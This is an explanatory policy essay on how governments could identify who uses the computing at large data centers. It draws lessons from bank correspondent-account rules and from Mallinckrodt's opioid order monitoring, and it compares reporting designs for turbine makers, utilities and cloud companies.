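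The Nairobi bank may also serve other banks. If a bank in Kampala sends payments through the Nairobi bank's account in New York, the New York bank should know about the arrangement and understand how the Nairobi bank controls it. The New York bank also needs a way to detect any such arrangements that the Nairobi bank hasn't disclosed. Anyone trying to identify who uses computing faces much the same problem when a cloud company sells it to resellers.

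FATF expects more of the New York bank if the exporter can use the account directly, for example by writing checks on it. The New York bank then needs procedures for identifying who ultimately uses the account. It must also be satisfied that the Nairobi bank has checked that customer and can provide the information on request. A substation built for one data center differs from a power plant on the grid in a similar way.

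### Questions about a single payment

The New York bank also monitors payments through the account. If the exporter usually receives $50,000 a month and then receives $2 million from a shipping company, the bank's monitoring system may flag the payment. The New York bank can then ask the Nairobi bank how long it has known the exporter, who owns the company, where the money came from and what the payment was for.

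According to FATF, the New York bank usually sends these questions after the payment has gone through. The answers may include a lot about the exporter, but FATF does not count the request as a full customer check. A bank that has not answered earlier requests may face closer monitoring.

In August 2016, the US Treasury and four banking regulators took the same position, saying US banks had "no general requirement" to investigate a foreign bank's customers, according to JD Supra's *Treasury and Other Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts*.

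This approach depends on the New York bank seeing each payment. A turbine maker has nothing comparable to watch, since the turbines may run just as before when a data center changes tenants.

### Pooled accounts

A lawyer, escrow agent or payment company often holds many clients' money in a single bank account under its own name. US customer identification rules generally require the bank to verify the account holder's identity, but not each client's. The Treasury kept this approach in a 2016 rule that required banks, from May 2018, to identify the people who own or control their business customers. If an intermediary counts as the customer, the bank identifies the intermediary's owners.

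The bank then has to rely on the intermediary's records if it needs to know whose money it holds. Synapse, an American company that connected financial apps to banks, went bankrupt in April 2024, and its records did not match the banks'. The bankruptcy trustee estimated that customers' money was short by $65 million to $96 million. That September, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks keep records of the individual owners behind certain pooled accounts. Its main concern was getting depositors their money back, but the records would also show who was using an account.

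A data center developer that buys turbines for several tenants is in a position similar to the lawyer's. Even if a manufacturer could rely on the developer to know its tenants, the manufacturer would still need the developer to keep good records of which turbines served which tenant.

### When the bank in the middle misleads the other

This system failed at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest. Its Estonian branch served many customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and needed accounts at American banks to move their dollars. In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy to commit bank fraud, admitting that it had misled American banks about the branch's customers and its controls against money laundering. According to the US Justice Department, the branch moved about $160 billion through American banks for its foreign customers between 2007 and 2016,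 though some of that money may have been legitimate.

The American banks asked Danske about its controls, as the rules required, and Danske gave false answers even though Danish and Estonian authorities supervised it. Supervision therefore does not guarantee that an intermediary tells the truth, but it does make lying riskier. Danske agreed to forfeit about $2 billion, whereas a developer that lied to a turbine maker about who its tenant was would probably face little more than a contract dispute under present rules.

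Banks can also respond to the risk by closing accounts. FATF uses the term "de-risking" for dropping whole countries or classes of customers instead of managing each one's risk. The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. It is hard to say how much of that decline came from customer checks, since FATF also mentions low profits, fines, sanctions and changes in banks' willingness to take risks. FATF also lists confusion over the phrase "know your customer's customer" among the causes, which is one reason it clarified that no such general duty existed.

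FATF worries that de-risking pushes payments into less regulated channels, where they are harder to trace. A strict duty on turbine makers could have a similar effect. GE Vernova has more demand than it can quickly meet, so it would lose little by turning away a small developer with no tenant yet. The developer might then buy from a packager or foreign manufacturer that the rule doesn't cover, while the largest technology companies, whose plans are easier to document, kept their places in the queue.

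### The duty to report suspicious orders

American law gives makers of controlled drugs a more active role. Opioid painkillers such as oxycodone have legitimate medical uses but are addictive and valuable on the black market. Under the Controlled Substances Act, every company that makes, distributes or dispenses them must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers and distributors must also run a system to detect suspicious orders, and they must report those orders to the DEA. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart from a customer's normal pattern.

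Drug manufacturers and distributors report their opioid transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS. But *Diverting Data and Drugs* (Lentacker, Pham and Chernesky, 2024), a study of Mallinckrodt's internal records, explains that the DEA cannot review every transaction, so it relies on the companies to look for problems. Americans legally bought 76 billion opioid pills between 2006 and 2012. Far fewer large gas turbines are sold, so an agency could plausibly examine every order.

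A suspicious order from a distributor may be hard to recognize because distributors buy in bulk for many pharmacies, and one pharmacy's unusual purchases can be hidden in a normal total. Mallinckrodt could see individual pharmacies' purchases because of the way it gave discounts.

### How a discount identifies the pharmacy

Suppose a manufacturer sells pills to distributors for $100 a bottle but has agreed to a price of $80 for certain pharmacies. The distributor sells to those pharmacies at $80 and asks the manufacturer to refund the $20 difference. Drug companies call this refund a chargeback. To get it, the distributor has to report the pharmacy's address and DEA registration number, and the date and size of the sale.

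The table follows a month of sales by two distributors, leaving out their own fees. The numbers are invented.

| Seller and buyer | Bottles | Price per bottle | Chargeback | Sale visible to the manufacturer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distributor 1 to Pharmacy A | 600 | $80 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Distributor 1 to Pharmacy B | 300 | $80 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Distributor 1 to Clinic C | 100 | $100 | None | No |
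| Distributor 2 to Pharmacy A | 500 | $80 | $10,000 | Yes |

The manufacturer can add up the claims and find that Pharmacy A bought 1,100 bottles, which neither distributor could work out from its own sales. But the manufacturer learns nothing about Clinic C, which paid full price.

Distributors have a financial reason to send this information, so no investigator has to persuade them. Distributor 1 would lose its $12,000 refund if it didn't name Pharmacy A. But the information arrives late, because a distributor claims the refund after the sale, when the pharmacy may already have the pills.

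### What Mallinckrodt did with the data

Mallinckrodt sold more opioid doses in the United States between 2006 and 2014 than any other manufacturer, according to Lentacker and colleagues. Many of those doses went to Florida, where some clinics prescribed opioids to almost anyone who paid. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mallinckrodt settles with DOJ for $35M in opioid investigation*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Mallinckrodt supplied about 500 million oxycodone pills to the state between 2008 and 2012, or 66% of all the oxycodone sold there.

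By 2009 at the latest, Mallinckrodt's compliance staff were using chargeback data to trace bottles to these clinics. The sales staff were also using it to find demand. In September 2010, a contact at KeySource, a distributor, asked a Mallinckrodt account manager about a Florida pharmacy that was ordering large amounts of oxycodone. The account manager checked the data and told him that the pharmacy was also buying from four other distributors, adding in a postscript that he should keep quiet about it. Buying from several distributors at once is a warning sign because it can keep each order small enough to escape notice, but the two men treated it as market intelligence.

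Mallinckrodt's software flagged 37,817 of roughly 53 million orders between 2003 and 2011, but the company stopped and reported no more than 33 of them. It reported none between August 2008 and October 2010, at the height of Florida's opioid crisis. Lentacker and colleagues take these figures from the New Hampshire attorney general's office. The company first labeled flagged orders "peculiar", which did not trigger the duty to report. An account manager then asked the distributor for an explanation, and almost any answer was enough. Account managers could earn more than $100,000 a year in bonuses based on sales.

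Mallinckrodt's internal messages are stronger evidence that the system failed than the low number of reports, because they show employees recognizing signs of diversion and continuing the sales. The low number alone does not prove failure, since the company still releases almost every flagged order today, under much closer supervision. In the second quarter of 2025, its staff released all but three flagged orders, and those three involved ordering or data-entry mistakes.

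A turbine maker that learned a tenant's name would face a similar temptation, so a rule requiring suppliers to collect tenants' names would need to limit how sales departments use them.

### The 2017 settlement

Mallinckrodt agreed in July 2017 to pay $35 million to settle the government's civil claims. The government alleged that the company had supplied more and more oxycodone from 2008 to 2011 without reporting suspicious orders, and that it had kept inaccurate records at a factory in Hobart, New York.

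Mallinckrodt admitted only part of this. In DEA's *Administrative Memorandum of Agreement*, it accepted that at certain times before 2012 parts of its monitoring system had not met the standards in two DEA letters to the industry, and that some of its record-keeping and security in Hobart had not followed DEA rules. The agreement was not an admission of liability for civil penalties. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Settlement Looks To Set New Benchmarks For Suspicious Order Monitoring*, the company denied breaking the rule on reporting suspicious orders. Mallinckrodt said it disagreed with the allegations and had settled to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a court case.

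For three years after its $35 million settlement, Mallinckrodt had to tell the DEA whenever it concluded from chargeback data or other information that a distributor's customer posed a risk of diversion. Its report had to name the distributor and the customer, give the dates and doses, and explain the concern, as far as the company knew them. *Mallinckrodt agrees to pay record $35 million settlement*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of New York, describes this as a move from "know your customer" to "know your customer's customer", using data the company already had.

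FATF had rejected a general duty of that kind for banks nine months earlier. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Mallinckrodt only had to study records that distributors were already sending and act on what it found. It did not have to interview every pharmacy in the country or verify who owned each one. Mallinckrodt's duty also came from a settlement, which did not establish what the law required of other manufacturers.

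### After the settlement

Mallinckrodt filed for bankruptcy in October 2020 while facing hundreds of lawsuits over opioids. It agreed with a group of states to accept a court order governing its opioid business, including how it monitored distributors and their customers. That order, the *Operating Injunction*, covers any transaction data the company collects on its direct customers' sales, including chargebacks. A court-appointed monitor, Gil Kerlikowske, followed the company's progress for almost five years.

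Kerlikowske (2025) reports in *Thirteenth Monitor Report*, his last, that some distributors bought opioids from Mallinckrodt without claiming chargebacks, so the company could not see where the pills went. Mallinckrodt suspended one of these distributors in February 2025 and agreed to reinstate it the next month, after it promised to provide chargeback data for all future purchases. A grocery chain that supplied its own stores agreed to share equivalent data, but was still working out how to do so when the monitorship ended.

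Mallinckrodt also had trouble acting on what it knew. It could refuse to pay chargebacks for sales to a suspicious pharmacy, but at first a distributor could still supply that pharmacy with Mallinckrodt's pills. The company therefore asked distributors to agree to cut off such pharmacies. By October 2025 it had reached written or verbal agreements with six direct customers.

Over the same period, Mallinckrodt suspended 37 direct customers after investigating them. Eleven of its 34 targeted visits to direct customers led to suspensions. Information from ten direct customers also led it to restrict more than 222 of their customers. Kerlikowske had no doubt that the company had become better at detecting diversion. The figures show much more action than in 2010, but they count decisions rather than diverted pills, and some of the pharmacies may have done nothing wrong. *Cut Off Without Warning*,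 a guide by the law firm Frier Levitt for pharmacies that Mallinckrodt has restricted, suggests that some of them dispute its decisions.

Mallinckrodt's methods became more like a bank's. Its staff now visit at least ten direct customers a year and send all of them detailed questionnaires about their monitoring systems. The company had found that distributors often know things about a pharmacy that chargeback data doesn't show, such as which drugs it dispenses. Mallinckrodt could use the data to decide where to look, but it still needed distributors to answer questions, and for years some took so long to reply that suspicious pharmacies kept receiving pills.

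### Which of these conditions power equipment meets

The New York bank can rely on the Nairobi bank to identify the coffee exporter because the Nairobi bank has its own legal duty to do so. A supervisor can inspect the Nairobi bank's files, and the bank loses its access to dollars if the New York bank closes its account. Buyers of power equipment rarely face anything like this. The regulators of Entergy and NIPSCO deal mainly with electricity prices and supply, and neither utility appears to have a duty to find out who rents computing from its data center customers. Crusoe and OnePWR apparently have no supervisor who checks what they know about compute users. The US government has approved some intermediaries in the chip trade in advance, but it has no such program for companies that buy turbines.

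The Mallinckrodt approach was possible because the supplier already had useful data, and power equipment comes closer to meeting that condition. Manufacturers learn a lot about the site, as the Indiana plants showed, and a manufacturer with a long service contract can keep tracking where a turbine is and how it is running. However, this data shows the machine's location and perhaps its owner, not the tenant. It could help find a large undeclared data center, but someone else would have to identify who uses the computing.

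Power equipment manufacturers could try to create something like a chargeback, for example by making a turbine's warranty depend on the owner registering the site and the company that buys its electricity. The owner would then have a financial reason to report, and the manufacturer could track turbines sold through packagers such as Dynamis. This would work less well for a transformer that needs little service, and an owner with something to hide could give up the warranty, much as a distributor can decline to claim a chargeback.

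Even a perfect version of such checks would probably trace a sale only part of the way to the end user. Mallinckrodt can use chargeback data to see which pharmacies bought its drugs from a distributor, but not which patients received them. In Abilene, if GE Vernova had looked one step past Crusoe, it would have found Oracle but not OpenAI.

The larger difference is timing. A payment already has a sender and a recipient when it reaches New York, and a distributor has already chosen the pharmacy when it claims a chargeback. Neither system was designed to identify a tenant that a developer chooses years after the sale. A bank can at least notice a new customer when that customer's payments start to pass through the account. A turbine maker would need someone to tell it every time a tenant signed or left.

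## Who should have to name the compute user

A turbine maker can't see a data center's leases, so a government that wants to know who will use the computing must require somebody to name that user. It could require the manufacturer to ask its buyer, or require flow-down clauses that pass the question along the chain of contracts. It could instead have the utility, EPC contractor or developer report to an authority. Finally, it could require a report from whoever signs a lease or computing contract with the user.

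### Four versions of the duty

The table gives one workable version of each design. The deadlines and penalties are suggestions, not terms of any existing law.

| Design | Trigger | Facts reported | Duty to update | Penalty for falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer asks its buyer | A firm order, then assignment, delivery and commissioning | Buyer, site, purpose, and the compute user if the buyer knows | Buyer reports changes until commissioning | Fine for a buyer that knowingly lies; manufacturer may stop deliveries |
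| Flow-down clauses | Each contract in the chain | Each company's own customer, plus any names it receives from that customer | Each company passes on changes within 30 days | Damages or termination under the contract |
| Intermediary reports | A contract to power, build or lease out a large data center | Site, power capacity, owner, and the tenant or electricity customer | Changes within 30 days, and a yearly confirmation | Fines, and loss of permits or grid connection |
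| Direct report | A large lease or computing contract with the compute user | Compute user, buildings, amount of computing, start and end dates | A new report when a contract starts, changes or ends | Fines, prosecution for deliberate lies, and loss of access to advanced chips |

Asking the buyer who will use the computing would be the easiest duty to add, because manufacturers already collect the site and technical details. The form would have to accept "not yet known" as an answer, or a company like OnePWR would have to guess. The manufacturer should be liable for ignoring a red flag, but not for believing a plausible lie. A government would also need a way to obtain the answers, which would otherwise stay in the files of manufacturers such as GE Vernova.

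Under flow-down clauses, each company can enforce the duty to name the compute user only against its own customer. If Oracle refused to name OpenAI, Crusoe could enforce the clause, but GE Vernova could not because it has no contract with Oracle. Every company in the chain would also learn the tenant's name, which many tenants are trying to prevent. A confidential report to an authority avoids that problem.

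A contractor may not know the tenant, which is the usual objection to reports by intermediaries. The rule should therefore ask each company only for facts it needs for its own business. An EPC contractor can name the owner that hired it and describe the site. A utility can name its electricity customer, and a landlord can name its tenant. If these reports overlap, the authority can compare them.

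Direct reporting deals best with changes of tenant. When Microsoft took the Abilene expansion, somebody had to sign a lease, and under this design that signature would have triggered a report. The rule would still need to cover two situations that a simple reading might miss:

- A company that runs its own models on its own chips in its own building has no lease or computing contract with a compute user. It would have to report itself, perhaps when it contracts for the site's power.
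- A cloud company may sell to a reseller. It would have to ask whether its customer uses the computing or sells it on, and the last reseller would have to make the report.

The reporting should stop at the compute user. A report would name Anthropic, for example, but not the millions of people who send questions to Claude.

International proposals already include measures similar to this design. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how companies use their computing.

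### How a chain loses a name

In the longest chain described at the start, the AI company's name must pass through a cloud tenant, a developer, an EPC contractor and a packager before it reaches the manufacturer. If each intermediary independently passes the name on with probability p, the probability that it gets through k intermediaries is p^k.

If four intermediaries must each pass on the compute user's name, and each does so with probability 0.8, the name gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. A company that deals with the compute user and reports directly, with the same reliability, succeeds with probability 0.8. The 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured how reliably these companies would pass on a name, but the gap is large for any ordinary value. To match the single report, each of the four intermediaries would have to pass the name on about 95% of the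 time.

Shorter chains do better. At Abilene, only Oracle and Crusoe stand between OpenAI and GE Vernova, so the probability would be 0.64.

A long chain becomes less reliable when the tenant changes, because the new name has to pass along the whole chain too. After one change, the probability that the manufacturer receives both the old and new names is about 0.17, compared with 0.64 if both are reported directly.

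Real companies probably wouldn't fail independently. If the only obstacle were a nondisclosure agreement that applied to all four intermediaries or none of them, the chain would be as reliable as the direct report. Most chains probably fall between these extremes, because some failures have a common cause and others are clerical mistakes.

The calculation changes when somebody wants to hide the user. If the four intermediaries have different probabilities, the chance of success is the product of all four. If one company refuses, its probability is zero, and so is the whole chain's, even if the other three are perfectly reliable. Someone who wants to hide the user therefore needs the help of only one intermediary, and can create one by setting up a special-purpose company.

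If a company openly refuses to name the compute user, the manufacturer at least knows the name is missing and can stop the sale if the law allows. A false name is more dangerous because the other companies may pass it along in good faith.

Direct reporting is also vulnerable to lies. It removes intermediaries who might lose the customer's name by accident, but a cloud company could still collude with its customer and report a front company to the authority. Danske, for example, lied to American banks that trusted it.

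The best defense is a second report from a company with different interests. A landlord could name the tenant that installed the chips, the tenant could name the compute user, and the chip seller could confirm who bought the chips. If two companies know who the user is and each independently has a 0.8 chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 0.96. A second report adds little if the same people control both companies, so the authority would need to know who owns them.

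### The five purchases under each design

The next table assumes that each rule was in force under American law and that every company answered honestly. "Site" means the data center's location, which may be far from the power plant. "First operation" means when the power equipment first runs. Many of these dates are in the future, so those entries assume that current plans hold.

| Purchase and stage | Manufacturer asks its buyer | Flow-down clauses | Intermediary reports | Direct report |
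| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entergy's first three plants: order, delivery and first operation | Site, purpose and user if Entergy is the buyer; perhaps less from a contractor | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and user |
| Crusoe's 29 turbines: order | Purpose; site and tenant for some | Purpose; site and user for some | Purpose; site and tenant for some | Site, purpose and user for leased buildings only |
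| Crusoe: delivery | Site and purpose; tenant if signed | Site and purpose; user if signed | Site and purpose; tenant if signed | Site, purpose and user if signed |
| Crusoe: first operation | Site, purpose and tenant | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and tenant | Site, purpose and user |
| OnePWR's generators: order | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Nothing definite | Nothing |
| OnePWR: delivery | Purpose and user if Anthropic is now the buyer | Purpose and user; site if chosen | Site, purpose and user if a site is under contract | Site, purpose and user if a site is under contract |
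| OnePWR: first operation | Site and purpose; user if the plant's owner knows | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and user |
| Indiana plants: order and delivery | Purpose if the contractor knows it | Site and purpose; user if signed | Site, purpose and Amazon | Site and purpose; user if signed |
| Indiana: first operation | Purpose, and probably Amazon | Site, purpose and user | Site, purpose and Amazon | Site, purpose and user |
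| Xinjiang: order, delivery and first operation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In the table, flow-down clauses look almost as good as direct reports, but only on the assumption that every company is honest and passes the information on without error. In the Indiana case, Amazon would have to name a cloud customer to NIPSCO, and the name would then pass from NIPSCO to GenCo, to the contractors and finally to the turbine maker. None of these companies needs that name to build or run a power plant.

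Reports by intermediaries work well in Louisiana, where the utility knew that Meta would probably use the computing. In Indiana they would name only Amazon, and in Abilene they would name only Oracle unless Crusoe volunteered what it knows about OpenAI. Such reports might be enough for a government that only wanted to know which companies controlled large data centers, but one that licensed training runs would also need reports from Amazon and Oracle.

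OnePWR probably could not have named a computing user for its generators in 2024. A rule could let it order early but require the data center's operator to name the user before operation begins, while the authority can still withhold permission.

A direct report identifies the user of a reported site but doesn't reveal sites that nobody has reported, a further limitation that the table only partly shows. A record of turbines delivered to an unexplained address could reveal such a site, even if it didn't name an AI company. In Xinjiang, neither kind of record would reach American authorities unless China collected and shared it.

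### What Texas asks of large electricity customers

Texas already requires large electricity customers to disclose some of their plans. *S.B. No. 6*, passed in May 2025, covers customers that ask for a new or larger connection to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) if the total load at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts. The Public Utility Commission of Texas may set a lower threshold. The law is meant to prevent other customers from paying for power lines to data centers that never get built, and to keep the grid reliable.

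The law requires the commission to set standards under which a customer must:

- tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could make it change, delay or withdraw this one;
- show that it controls the site, through ownership, a lease or another legal interest;
- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study;
- once connected, describe any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand but can't export power to the grid.

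The utility must pass the information about generators to ERCOT, which can also obtain other information the utility collects to check compliance. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains this way is exempt from public records requests. The law is therefore a good model for confidential reporting from a customer to its utility and then to a central body.

It also addresses power equipment, but the ten turbines at Abilene produce about 360 megawatts, or 30% of the campus's planned 1,200. They would fall below the 50% threshold even if the law otherwise applied to them.

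#### Whether the law reaches tenants

The statute doesn't require a customer to name its tenants. It defines a large load customer to include the entity that requests the connection and that entity's successor. The utility will therefore learn a tenant's name if the tenant requests the connection itself, but a developer can meet the requirements without saying who will occupy the building. The statute also doesn't require disclosure of a cloud company's customers. A customer with similar requests elsewhere may withhold or anonymize "competitively sensitive details" about those requests, which could well include a prospective tenant's name.

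Officials soon noticed that an applicant may not be the company behind the project. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) listed dealing with an owner or operator, as opposed to the tenant, among the lessons in slides about its early experience with the law.

The commission could ask for more than the statute requires. It adopted its detailed standards on September 18, 2026, after dropping a nonrefundable fee and extending some deadlines from its March draft (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In November, its staff proposed a standard contract for large customers. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the contract would require the disclosures listed in the new standards, including water and energy use, and let ERCOT and the commission's staff audit and verify them. The article doesn't mention tenants, so it is unclear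 whether the standards require their names.

The Texas approach would be easy to extend. The standard contract could require the customer to list the tenant of each building and say whether that tenant runs its own models or sells computing to others. The commission would then learn that Oracle is the tenant at Abilene, and a separate rule could require Oracle to name OpenAI.

#### When to ask, and what to withhold

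Texas also shows why it matters when applicants are asked. By August 2026, ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, while the whole grid's record peak demand was a little over 90. In September it excluded 373 projects, totaling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study of large customers. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the commission, had said in June that much of the requested load would never come to Texas. If every applicant had to name a compute user when it applied, many would name companies that had only discussed a lease, at sites that nobody would build.

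It would be better to require the compute user's name when the site needs approval to draw power from the grid. By then the building exists and probably has a tenant. The authority could collect the owner's name and the site's location with the original application, then refuse to let the data center start operating until the applicant also names the compute user.

Developers may fear being refused a grid connection more than being fined. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue and warned that projects that failed to disclose their ownership and finances could lose access to the grid. ERCOT paused approvals that let data centers of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power, and at the end of November there was no public sign that it had resumed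 them. But an audit of ownership could still miss the tenant, as it might have at Hyperion.

The law sets no specific penalty for a false disclosure, although other Texas laws may. ERCOT has made lying riskier for some applicants. To enter one category of its group study, a project had to provide a notarized attestation and evidence of site control and financial security, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). A sworn statement gives investigators a named person to question if the answer is wrong, and a tenant report could require one too.

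The commission's staff has also asked whether to ban customers from assigning the standard contract to someone else. A ban would not cover the sale of the special-purpose company that signed the contract, or a change of tenant, so a duty to report these events would be more useful.

### Joining site records to ownership records

No single record fully shows who uses the computing at a site. Power records best show where a large data center is, while chip sales records show who owns the hardware. Public data already shows how much the two can differ in coverage.

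Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch had located the facilities housing about 3 million of these chips (15%) and had traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. The data are from 2025, according to the paper, and these shares may have changed as companies installed more chips.

Epoch looked only for facilities large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so the low share for sites doesn't mean that the other 85% of the chips were in hidden data centers. Still, at most 15% of the chips could have both a known owner and a place in Epoch's set of located facilities. At least 63% had a known owner but were outside that set, and a list of large grid connections might supply their addresses.

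Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to a particular company, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s in one place, they would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be very hard to hide. They would be much easier to miss if they were spread over hundreds of buildings.

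An authority could link the records by giving each data center building an identification number and requiring that number on every report. The following example is invented and assumes that 1,000 chips need one megawatt.

| Record | Source | Entry for the site | Unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Utility, or supplier of on-site turbines | 100 megawatts, buildings 1 and 2 | Nothing yet |
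| Chips | Chip seller and the chips' owner | 60,000 chips, owned by a cloud company, building 1 | 40 megawatts |
| Computing | Cloud company | 45,000 chips, used by one AI developer, building 1 | 15,000 chips |

The authority would then ask why 40 megawatts had no recorded chips and why 15,000 chips had no named user. Building 2 might be empty, or someone might have installed chips there from a seller outside the system. The 15,000 chips might serve many customers too small to report. The power record can't show which explanation is right, but without it nobody would have known to ask about the 40 megawatts.

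Company names would be a poor way to match the records. Laidley and Evest sound unrelated, and the registered owner of the Abilene plant is an association. Coordinates are better but can still combine neighboring sites, as they would for the OpenAI and Microsoft buildings in Abilene. For a plant that feeds the grid, such as the one at Wheatfield, even exact coordinates would not locate the data center. It would be more useful to match records by the point where the data center takes its power, which the utility knows.

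Some data centers have no utility. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) notes that a site with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, although it might still have to register with the commission. The manufacturer's record is much more valuable for these sites. If Caterpillar reported delivering several hundred megawatts of generators to a site with no grid application, an authority could look for the matching data center, even if Caterpillar didn't know the tenant.

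*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar combination on a much larger scale. The agreement would halt the development of AI far more capable than people, and governments would locate existing chips through supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, power monitoring, inspections and intelligence work. Combining sources makes it harder for one dishonest company to defeat the system, but a government trying to hide a site could interfere with several sources at once.

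The joined records would be sensitive because they would show how much computing each AI developer has and where, which competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would want to know. The authority could reduce the risk of exposing this information by keeping the computing reports separate from the other records and joining them only to check a particular site. That would slow routine checks, but a leak could make companies less willing to report honestly.

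### Small buyers and the size threshold

All four designs need a minimum size, or a hospital with a server room might have to file the same reports as Meta. The Texas threshold of 75 megawatts is reasonable for protecting a grid but very high for overseeing AI, because a site of that size can run roughly 75,000 H100s.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations. An H100 can do about 10^15 a second, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. On these assumptions:

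| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 calculations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75,000 H100s | 75 megawatts | 9 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 3 days |
| 16 H100s | 16 kilowatts | 5 years |

The 16 chips in the last row match the largest group that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. A reporting rule at that level would cover many universities and small companies, and the authority would learn almost nothing from their purchases of power equipment, because 16 kilowatts is an ordinary load for a commercial building.

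A 10-megawatt threshold would be a more practical starting point for reports based on power. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though this was probably an undercount. For data centers above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. The lower threshold would catch more AI developers but require many times more reports, mostly from sites that have little to do with advanced AI.

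The choice of who has to name the compute user also affects the burden on small buyers. A switchgear maker often can't tell whether an order is for a small building or part of a large campus, so if it had to ask about compute users, it would probably send every buyer the same form. Utilities and landlords know the total size of a site, so they could leave small customers out. A cloud company could report only customers above a certain amount of computing, and the authority could add up contracts that one customer had split among several companies.

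Small developers also need protection from manufacturers that would rather turn them away than risk a fine. A developer that has no tenant yet should be able to say so, order equipment and report the tenant later. It would then pay for the report when it signs its first large lease, when it has income to cover the cost and a lawyer already working on the contract.
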